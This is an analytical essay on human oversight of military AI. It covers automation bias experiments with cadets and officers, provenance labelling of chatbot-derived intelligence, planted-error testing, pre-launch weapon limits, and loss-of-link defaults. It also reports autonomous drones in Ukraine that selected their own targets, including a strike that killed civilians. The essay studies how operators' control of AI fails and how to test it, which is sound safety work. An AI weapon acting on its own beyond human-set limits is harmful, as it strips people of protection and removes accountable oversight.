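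The note has to show whether software only arranged the paragraphs or also supplied the judgment about what was in the hold. A general label such as "produced with AI assistance" would take less effort, but if analysts use AI to format every report, every report will carry the label and readers will soon learn to skip it. The note should also show when two reports rely on the same chatbot answer, because otherwise the second would look like independent confirmation of the first.

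CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them, according to the Maritime Executive. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the strike in Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also want standards that keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence product sent out. No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human error. A requirement to show where each claim came from would be easier to enforce. An inspector could pick 50 claims from reports already in circulation and ask an officer who had not seen them before to trace each one to its source. The inspector could then count how many led to a document, an intercept or a named analyst, and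 how many to a chatbot.

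## Whether operators catch the AI's mistakes

A note saying that a chatbot inferred a ship's cargo helps only if the commander reading it is willing to doubt the chatbot. Doubting a machine too little is automation bias, which the Patriot crew seems to have shown when it trusted a false missile label. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues cite as an example the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

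Automation bias can lead operators to accept a wrong label, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a real attacker because the software never flagged it, which is an error of omission.

### Counting errors in both directions

Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks to an operator, and 100 of the proposals are wrong. The operator rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones.

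| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right proposals | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong proposals | 40 | 60 |

The operator stops 60 errors, lets 40 through and blocks 45 sound proposals. About 4.5% of the accepted proposals are wrong, compared with 10% if nobody had checked.

A commander who knew only that the operator had rejected 105 proposals could not tell how well the operator was checking. Someone who rejected 105 at random would stop about 10 errors and block about 95 sound proposals. The share of correct decisions isn't much more informative, because it is 91.5% for this operator and 90% for someone who approves everything. Testers therefore need to know which proposals were wrong, and to report the rejection rates for wrong and sound proposals separately.

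The value of checking also depends on how often the software is wrong. This operator blocks three sound proposals for every four errors stopped. If the software improved until only 10 proposals in 1,000 were wrong, an operator with the same habits would stop 6 errors and block about 50 sound proposals, or about eight for every error stopped. Blocking that many sound proposals may be acceptable in a planned strike, but it could be disastrous on a ship under attack.

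Automation bias does not explain all 40 missed errors. If the operator would have misjudged 25 of the 100 cases the AI got wrong even without advice, the advice accounts for only about 15 of the 40. To measure the advice's effect, researchers can ask people to answer before they see it, give some people no advice, or say that the same advice came from a human.

Asking people whether they trust AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its mistakes. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that US service members questioned the merits of working with machines in hypothetical scenarios, but someone with those doubts may still accept the AI's label while a countdown is running.

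### Friend or foe?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) provide a civilian baseline in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft.

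In most test rounds, a supposed teammate offered an identification after the participant had answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers described it as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They also randomized whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those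 who had got them all wrong.

These rates show how often people gave way to the AI, but a change can correct a mistake as well as cause one. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 participants fully answered both quiz questions about AI. The best sign that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly when practising. Among them, accurate use of the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

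Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the civilians.

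This time the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

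The real gap between cadets and civilians may be even wider, because someone who has already chosen the wrong answer cannot switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If each group did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%.

But with two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to switch when a thoroughly tested system disagrees, so much of the civilians' apparent bias may have been a sensible response to their low skill. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

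The civilians also answered three years earlier than the cadets, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because recognising an aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task, but people's expectations of AI may have changed. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. The cadets may have learned their scepticism at West Point, or from three more years of seeing chatbots make mistakes.

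The study provides much weaker evidence about algorithm aversion. It reports a rate of about 45% in both groups, but this probably isn't the share of good advice that people rejected. The 516 cadet rounds behind the figure seem to include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. (236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524.) If half of that advice was right, the 229 supposed rejections would mean cadets rejected right advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the 229 include cases where cadets already had the right answer and kept it. The study's lower rates of automation bias, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, seem to use the same totals.

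The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would notice an attacker that the software had missed.

### Approving a strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, worked with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler on research much closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess intelligence about a target, provided by either an AI or human analysts.

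Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, states only that explanations reduce the aversion to AI.

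Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations. The large military sample makes this a serious challenge to that assumption. But the study compares responses to advice from an AI and from human officers, so it doesn't measure whether people catch wrong advice. Suppose people approved 80% of strikes based on intelligence from officers and 70% of those based on AI. They would show aversion to AI by this measure, yet the strikes they approved could still include all of the AI's errors. The lower approval rate would also be justified if the AI were less accurate than the officers.

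The finding about explanations needs the same caution. If more detail makes people approve right and wrong proposals equally often, it removes the aversion but lets more errors through. A reader's comment under Schneier's post suggests that only the second experiment included the extra source data. If so, the evidence comes from comparing two experiments, which is weaker than randomly assigning people to see the detail or not.

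The result is hard to reconcile with accounts of hurried Lavender reviews, but the settings were very different. People in an experiment have no commander waiting for more targets, and they know researchers are studying their decisions.

### Deciding whether to shoot

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect AI advice in a shooting task. Trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each 20-second video, a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. The gunner aimed with a mouse and either fired or held fire. Some videos had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, some had incorrect ones, and some had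 none.

The first 54 cadets made the correct decision 78% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% with correct labels, 78% with no labels and 76% with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too clearly to need labels, so they blurred and darkened the videos for another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell to 69%, but labels still made no statistically detectable difference.

With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a large effect. In the researchers' model, the probability of a correct decision about a uniformed person with a rifle in a blurred video was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label. Even this 17-point difference could have been due to chance.

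The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half of the ones they saw were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing a mistake, even when its later labels were correct. The result is therefore weak evidence of how soldiers would treat software that is right 99 times in 100.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, but their model suggests the opposite. For a clear video with an incorrect label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision is 94% when a uniformed person carried a rifle and 32% when the person carried an oddly shaped camera. This means about two thirds of cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. Labels would have been most useful for the camera, but the model assumes that a label has the same effect whatever the person is carrying, so it cannot show whether correct labels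 prevented any of those shots.

Most cadets felt confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones. Their confidence was higher with the blurred videos, although they made more mistakes.

### Why the results differ

Whether operators catch the AI's mistakes depends partly on whether they had already formed a judgment before seeing its advice. In the aircraft task, everyone had already given an answer, so following wrong advice meant changing it. The Patriot crew had no earlier judgment to defend. The cadets' 8.3% would probably have been higher if the console had shown the label first.

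People also rely less on advice when they can see the target. The Australian cadets were watching a person on video, so a label gave them little new information. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. An analyst reviewing a list of suspected militants usually has no image that could show whether a man belongs to an armed group. Experiments with visible targets may therefore underestimate automation bias in that kind of work.

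The stakes may explain the Israeli result. Participants who misidentified an aircraft put no lives at risk, while the Israeli personnel had to consider civilian casualties. Concern for civilians widened the gap between how they treated intelligence from AI and from humans, although it should make people careful with any source. Perhaps officers expect a disastrous strike to be harder to defend if a machine recommended it.

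Operators may not show that caution under veto control, where a strike goes ahead unless they stop it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An operator who prefers to do nothing will block a strike that needs approval but allow one under veto control. Operators' aversion to AI when their approval is required is therefore no reason to expect them to veto its mistakes.

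Training may explain some of the West Point result, but bad advice can still mislead trained people. In the Belgian time-pressure experiments, cadets and officers were more likely to choose wrongly when the AI recommended the wrong choice. Kahn and colleagues also did not find that people with more AI background were less likely to follow wrong advice, after controlling for whether they were at West Point. If the academy made the difference, the reason may be its general military training or the kind of students it admits.

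None of these experiments reproduces long experience with a system that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft and Australian experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct labels in a row may well be less alert than any of these participants.

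### Judging before seeing the advice

If making their own judgment first helps people resist bad advice, designers can build that step in. The ship's console could show the camera image of track 14 and prompt the operator to choose "hostile", "friendly" or "unsure" before it displays the software's label. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think.

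Civilian evidence is mostly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which forcing functions reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar finding when people were asked to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and operators who dislike a step may click through it.

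Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. They worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, and an armed force cannot assume that all its operators enjoy it.

None of the military studies above properly tested whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps operators catch its mistakes. Every West Point cadet answered first, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice before answering. A proper test would randomly assign cadets to answer before or after seeing the advice. It would also count how often they rejected correct advice, because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it even when it is wrong.

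The step also lengthens every review, and therefore the queue of waiting proposals. A faster version would hide the label in one out of ten reviews, chosen at random, which would add little time to the average review. Testers could then see how well operators judge without the software and estimate how many missed errors are due to automation bias.

For some decisions, operators cannot form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. If software has combined thousands of phone records to produce a name, an analyst cannot form a view from a few seconds with the raw data. It may be more practical to show the analyst the two or three most important records first and the score afterwards.

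### Alternatives and quick checks

A console could show the operator a second possible interpretation alongside the first, much as doctors sometimes have to name another possible diagnosis before they accept the first one. For example, it could display "Track 14: hostile drone. Could also be the ship's helicopter with a faulty transponder." The operator could then check the second possibility by calling whoever is controlling the helicopter.

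An alternative interpretation from the same software may share its mistakes. If the software has no data showing that the helicopter has taken off, it may leave the helicopter off the list, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the list is complete. Asking operators to think of an alternative themselves avoids this problem but takes longer. Designers could reserve that step for planned strikes and have the console supply the alternative when operators have only seconds to decide.

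Explanations work best when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations more often. A line reading "transponder reply: friendly" beside a hostile label makes the label easy to check, while a page on how the classifier weighs radar returns does not.

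Of the four studies, only the Israeli one tested such a feature on military personnel. The feature gave extra detail about the target rather than rival interpretations, and the published summaries do not show whether the detail helped people reject wrong targets.

### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A military version would insert proposals that testers know are wrong.

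Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 proposals and an operator reviews 100 per shift. The operator would see a real error about once in ten shifts and might never find out about it. If the unit planted one error per shift, it would have 50 known errors after 50 shifts. If the operator had rejected 30 of them, the catch rate would be 60%. The planted errors would also break up the long runs of correct advice that seem to make people complacent.

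The Australian experiment shows the danger of planting too many errors, because the cadets stopped trusting correct labels too. One planted error in a hundred is far fewer than one in two, but a unit should track how often operators reject correct proposals after it starts planting errors. Telling operators immediately after each planted error that it was deliberate might limit the loss of trust, since they would know that the software had not failed.

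Under veto control, an operator who misses a planted error would let the weapon fire unless something else stopped it. Planted errors therefore belong in simulators and in target lists that people review well before an attack, with a separate check to remove every planted item. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that testers have thought of. A crew that catches a planted friendly aircraft with a clear transponder reply might still miss one whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's had.

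Researchers at West Point and in Australia gave military trainees false advice to see how they would respond. Neither team tested whether planting errors regularly makes people better at catching real ones.

### Training on the system's own mistakes

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI can improve people's judgment of its advice. Their study could not prove this, because the cadets differed from the civilians in too many other ways. The nine-country results are also a reason for caution about very short courses, because people with a little AI background deferred to the AI more often than those with almost none. The survey doesn't show that the knowledge caused this.

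Operators may not learn much from experience alone. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 civilian video-game players commanded aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and another how many to keep for defence. The advisers were well trained in some games and poorly trained in others. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then got their final result. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser or changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

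A military operator may wait much longer than seven minutes to learn whether a target was correct, if anyone finds out at all. Training should therefore replay individual decisions soon afterwards and show which advice was wrong and what evidence was available at the time. Parakh and Feigh also cite research in which people relied more on an AI when its first suggestion was correct than when it was wrong. This is a reason to include an AI mistake early in a course, before trainees get used to accepting every label.

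A general warning that AI makes mistakes could make operators more suspicious of every proposal. Suppose such a warning led the operator in the earlier example to reject 70% of wrong proposals instead of 60%, and 15% of right ones instead of 5%. The operator would stop 10 more wrong proposals but block 90 more right ones. Teaching crews when a particular system fails, for instance that it confuses descending aircraft with missiles, would be more useful. If that raised the rejection rate for wrong proposals to 75% and left the rate for right ones at 5%, the operator would stop 15 more wrong proposals without blocking any more right ones.

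These figures are invented, but a unit could measure the real ones by randomly assigning half its crews to the general warning and half to the specific training. All the crews would review the same mix of right and wrong proposals. For the specific training to count as better, the crews who received it would have to miss fewer errors than the others without blocking more sound proposals, and do so again some months later, when they have had time to forget the training.

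## Limits set before launch, and what happens when contact is lost

Even well-trained crews miss some errors, so designers also set limits before launch on what a weapon can do. For example, they can physically block a gun from turning towards a town, so that a tired operator cannot hit the town by mistake.

In its draft *Rolling text* of December 18, 2025, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS, 2025) asks states to restrict what types of target a weapon can attack on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times. It also asks them to set a defined perimeter and allow attacks on military objects only. The experts had reached only provisional consensus on this wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, but no such treaty exists yet.

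### How a weapon checks its limits

A limit works only if the weapon can measure what it is supposed to limit.

| Limit | How the weapon checks it | Error that defeats it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Compares the target's estimated position with a stored boundary | Position estimate drifts, or the map is slightly offset | Place valid targets just outside the boundary and add realistic position errors |
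| Duration | Clock counts down from launch | Clock restarts after a brief loss of power | Interrupt the power halfway through a mission |
| Target type | Compares sensor data with learned categories | A civilian truck resembles a military one from above | Include lookalikes that the developers never used in training |
| Number of attacks | Counter | Several weapons each keep a separate count | Offer a group more targets than it may attack |
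| Surroundings | Searches for people near the target and checks a map of protected sites | A roof hides people, or the map predates a new shelter | Hide dummies near valid targets and count the attacks |

Area is the easiest limit to write down, but it needs a margin. Suppose a commander allows attacks inside a square 500 m wide. If the target's estimated position can be wrong by 40 m and the warhead can injure people 50 m away, the weapon should not attack any target within 90 m of the edge. That leaves a square 320 m wide, about 41% of the original area. A commander who finds this too small may draw a larger square, and its margin could then include houses.

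The duration should depend on how quickly the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose scouts find an area empty just before launch, and a civilian wanders in once every two hours on average. If arrivals are random, the chance that at least one civilian has entered is 8% after ten minutes and 39% after an hour. In an area four times as large with the same density of traffic, the chance after ten minutes is 28%.

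Surroundings are the hardest to check, because the weapon's sensors have to confirm that nobody is there. If half the yard around a truck is under a roof, a camera detecting no people is very weak evidence that the yard is empty. A cautious design would treat any place hidden from the sensor as occupied, though in a town this would rule out most attacks.

Under the UN draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. A tester can check this by comparing the limits stored after each trial with those the operator entered.

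Testing a limit requires trials in which the right result is no attack. In a large Ukrainian test of automatic guidance, seven companies' drones had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, a company needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six companies passed. A system that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The pass mark counted only hits, so it could not show whether a drone would have avoided attacking a civilian van or an armoured vehicle beyond a boundary. Three attempts would also be too few to show this, because a weapon that stayed within its limits in all three could still break them in up to 63% of attempts, at 95% confidence.

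### The test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out an attack in which people controlled little more than the area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist at a press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line in an autonomous "Terminator mode", and nobody could contact them or see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

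The test probably took place around the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) gives that date and says the claim became public on June 10, 2026. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also says the test happened "about two years ago", near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, but places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which usually means 2023. The 2024 date fits better because the battle for Chasiv Yar began that spring. The account comes only from one man in the drone business, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

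If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, people chose the area, the batteries limited the duration, and the number of drones limited the number of attacks, assuming that each drone could strike only once. Kokhanovskyy mentions no restriction on targets beyond what the software could recognise, and none on what could be near them. Nothing would have protected a medic, a surrendering soldier or a resident who had stayed behind in the area. The attack could be lawful only if everyone in the area was a lawful target and remained one until the last drone came down.

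That may have been true, but it seems hard to check. There was no video, and ten drones produced three known hits. The other drones may have missed, struck the same targets or hit something the inspectors didn't find. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds for investigators.

Restricting the type of target as well might not have protected bystanders. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a chosen site, where it picked its own final target, such as a propane tank. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator.

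Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Fuel tanks at petrol stations are also a poor target category, because people are likely to be standing near them. A limit on surroundings might have prevented the deaths, but only if it had covered the drone's whole route as well as the tank.

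### Stopping a weapon after launch

Some weapons can still be stopped after launch if something unexpected appears. Every abort feature has a last moment when it can be used, which depends partly on where the weapon goes after the abort.

Crews already steer some weapons to a safe place after release. A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light that the crew keeps on the target. If a civilian walks into view, the crew can move the spot to empty ground chosen before release, and the missile follows. Aircrews call this "shifting cold".

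Suppose the empty ground is 150 m to one side and the missile can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s². The sideways distance is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the missile needs about 4 seconds to cover it. If the link delay and moving the laser take another 2 seconds, the last usable moment is about 6 seconds before impact. Ground 600 m away would be safer from the blast, but the turn alone would take nearly 8 seconds, making the last usable moment about 10 seconds before impact. The crew also has to know that the safe place is still empty, which is difficult when its camera is pointed at the target.

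A weapon that destroys itself in the air doesn't need empty ground to aim for, but its fragments still fall on anyone below. One that disarms itself leaves explosives that someone may find. The UN draft lists these two mechanisms and timely deactivation, joined by "and/or", so on a plain reading, a weapon with no stop command would satisfy the clause if it destroyed itself after an hour. That seems too lenient, because the weapon could attack several wrong targets in that time.

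### Four defaults when contact is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. It can stop, return, wait, or continue under its last orders.

A gun on the ground can stop by holding fire. This is usually the safest default for bystanders, but it may leave a base undefended. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so it has to land or crash, perhaps with its warhead intact.

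Returning saves the weapon and gets it away from the target, but it requires enough fuel and a route on which friendly forces will not mistake the aircraft for an attacker. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that the "Terminator" mode comes on when a drone loses contact well beyond the point from which it has enough energy to return. Tom's Hardware instead reported that people sent the drones out with the mode already on. If Svitan is right about how the software normally works, the drone chooses the target instead of a person when the radio link is lost.

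Waiting works for short interruptions, but it uses fuel or battery power needed for the return flight. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left, a 12-minute flight home and a 3-minute reserve can wait 5 minutes.

Continuing the mission is the most useful default for an army that often loses contact with its weapons, but also the most dangerous for anyone who has entered the area since launch. Much of the danger depends on whether the last order was to hit a chosen target or to search for one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that keep homing in on a target after interference cuts them off from their operators, but that cannot distinguish targets on their own. A drone flying at 25 m/s covers the last 500 m in 20 seconds, so the operator's choice is at most 20 seconds old when the drone hits. A drone that keeps searching for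 new targets may attack something nobody has looked at.

Under veto control, the default also affects how much protection the veto gives. The weapon treats the lack of a veto as permission to fire, but operators can't send a veto when the link is down. Suppose operators would stop 72 of 100 wrong engagements, as in the earlier example, but the link is down in 30% of all engagements, right or wrong. If the weapon continues without contact, operators stop only about 50 of the 100. If it holds fire without contact, about 80 are prevented, because the 30 with no link are stopped as well.

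Holding fire would also cancel 270 of every 900 sound engagements, so an army under attack may reject it. In that case, a commander should order any exception beforehand, for a short time and against a narrow class of targets, such as missiles approaching from the open sea. An exception should not arise because a programmer never specified that the system should hold fire.

To apply a safe default, the weapon has to detect that the link is down. The console can send a short signal every second to confirm that it is working, and the weapon can refuse to attack unless the signals continue throughout the veto window. The weapon should also require one more signal after the countdown ends, because a break in the link during the last second could otherwise keep a stop command from getting through. These signals confirm that the console is connected, but not that anyone is sitting at it.

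A safe default also helps a weapon comply with the clause on limits in Directive 3000.09, because a weapon without a link cannot receive further input from its operator. Testers should cut the link before target selection, during the countdown and after release, restoring it each time. An approval sent before the break that arrives two minutes later should have expired.

### Control at design or in the moment

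Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that people should exercise most of their control before the fighting starts. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A hurried operator who sees a white van has the same weak clues as the software and may also be tired or frightened. Santoro reasons that if the operator can use clues such as the van's movements, developers can in principle build them into a model.

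Santoro's best point is that a government should decide openly and in advance whether to accept more false alarms or more missed bombs, because otherwise each operator will decide differently. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass, 10 of them carrying explosives. One software setting flags 9 of the 10 and 50 harmless vans, while a stricter one flags 6 of the 10 and 5 harmless vans. The stricter setting spares 45 harmless vans but lets three more bombs through. Whichever setting the government chose, operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden change in the pattern of attacks.

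In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University also propose exercising control earlier. They argue that by the time a person can exercise a final veto, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would sacrifice the software's speed. They would therefore translate the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that shape everything the software does.

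They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), ordered by how quickly its parts change. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast parts are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part to produce S(f), what the system actually does. In their diagram, influence shifts from supervision to the machine's own response as conditions become more dynamic.

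The criticism of the final veto is sound, but Annett and Giordano give no values for W(f), no worked example and no test. Weightings are also unsuitable for some rules. If software scores an attack by subtracting a penalty for nearby civilians from the target's value, a valuable enough target will outweigh any finite penalty, so a ban on attacking a hospital has to be a constraint. How fast a factor changes is also a poor guide to its importance, because a soldier can surrender in a second and that should override everything else.

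A week earlier, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described a version of the same model with auditable decision logs and compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation. That version would be easier to turn into requirements, because a tester can check whether a weapon stops at a checkpoint.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, defends human judgment in the moment. Ramos recalls a firefight in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised the shooting, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged contradictions that day, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos argues that in close combat among civilians, software computes probabilities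 and cannot judge what people intend.

The episode supports Santoro at least as well as Ramos. An experienced leader with good information made the decision in person and still got it wrong, because every available source agreed. An advance rule against firing near a friendly squad's last reported position might have prevented the mistake, if the positions were up to date. The claim that people read intentions better than software also needs testing, since the Australian shooting experiment suggests that many cadets would shoot someone holding a camera.

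Surrender is a harder case for Santoro. Anyone writing the rules can foresee that soldiers will surrender, but not every way they will show it. They might raise their hands, wave a shirt, or arrange by radio the night before to walk out along a certain road. A person who has never seen someone surrender by waving a shirt will probably understand it at once, while a model that has learned only raised hands may not. Santoro replies to such objections that if a situation is too new for a well-trained model, a single stressed operator is unlikely to handle it better, but that doesn't follow. Developers could measure the difference by showing soldiers and software the same videos of unfamiliar surrenders, with the same time limit.

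Changed circumstances are even harder to handle, because the sensor data may not contain the necessary fact. A ceasefire may begin at noon, or a clinic may move into an empty school. Software cannot infer either change from a camera image, but an operator may learn of it from headquarters. Santoro's argument against late overrides is about operators who have "no more information than the system itself possesses". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little more than that, but the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to go back to the underlying intelligence.

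The value of a late veto therefore depends on whether the operator has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. An experiment could give one group of operators only the software's data and another group a radio link to headquarters as well, then compare how many wrong attacks each group stops. If the second group does no better, Santoro is probably right about that weapon, and the money for the veto would be better spent on the weapon's limits.

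Once contact is lost, the operator can no longer use what they know to direct the weapon, and the most recent human judgment guiding it is that of whoever set the mission's limits. An officer who knows the area that day should usually set them, rather than an engineer two years earlier. The officer has more time than an operator facing a countdown and can ask which roads people are using, where friendly patrols will be, and when a ceasefire begins. If the ceasefire begins at noon, the weapon's permission to attack should expire before then, whether or not anyone can still reach it.

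## Testing a control feature before it is used

The operator of the ship's gun in the invented example could fail to stop it from firing at the helicopter, even if an officer has set careful limits and a designer has provided a clear screen. A navy has to put operators at the console and count how often they fail. It might start from the gun maker's promise that "a trained operator will stop a wrong engagement in time".

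Before testing that claim, the navy has to define its terms. "Trained" could mean that the operator finished the planned course three months ago and hasn't practised since. A "wrong engagement" could be one that the captain would have forbidden if given all the facts. "In time" should mean that the gun held fire, so a stop command that arrives even slightly too late counts as a miss. No test can show that operators never miss, so the navy has to replace "will" with a rate, such as stopping at least 95% of wrong engagements.

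### Setting up the test

The people at the console in the test should resemble those who will use it at sea. The maker's engineers know where the software fails, and a captain who is asked for volunteers will probably send the best crew. The test team should draw names at random from the sailors due to take the post, give them only the planned training, and test some of them at the end of a night watch. The choice of people can change the result a lot. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, civilians switched to wrong advice about twice as often as West Point cadets.

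The first scenarios come from the hazard analysis, such as a helicopter with a faulty transponder or a track that stops and returns under a new number. Testers can find others by running the software on recorded radar data from many patrols and collecting the objects it mislabels, since errors that testers make up may be easier to spot than real ones.

Neither developers nor operators should see the scenarios beforehand. The US Department of Defense already has a similar rule for data. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which tests how well they work for their users in realistic conditions. The manual requires an independent set of test data that shares no items with the development data and that testers keep from the developers. The set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.

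The navy also needs to compare the new console with something, such as the current console or the new one without the feature being tested. Small differences take many trials to detect. If operators miss 10% of wrong engagements on the old console and 5% on the new one, a test needs about 435 independent trials on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Fewer trials are needed if every operator uses both consoles, because each person's results on one can be compared with their results on the other. Half the operators should start on the old console and half on the new one, so that practice doesn't favour either.

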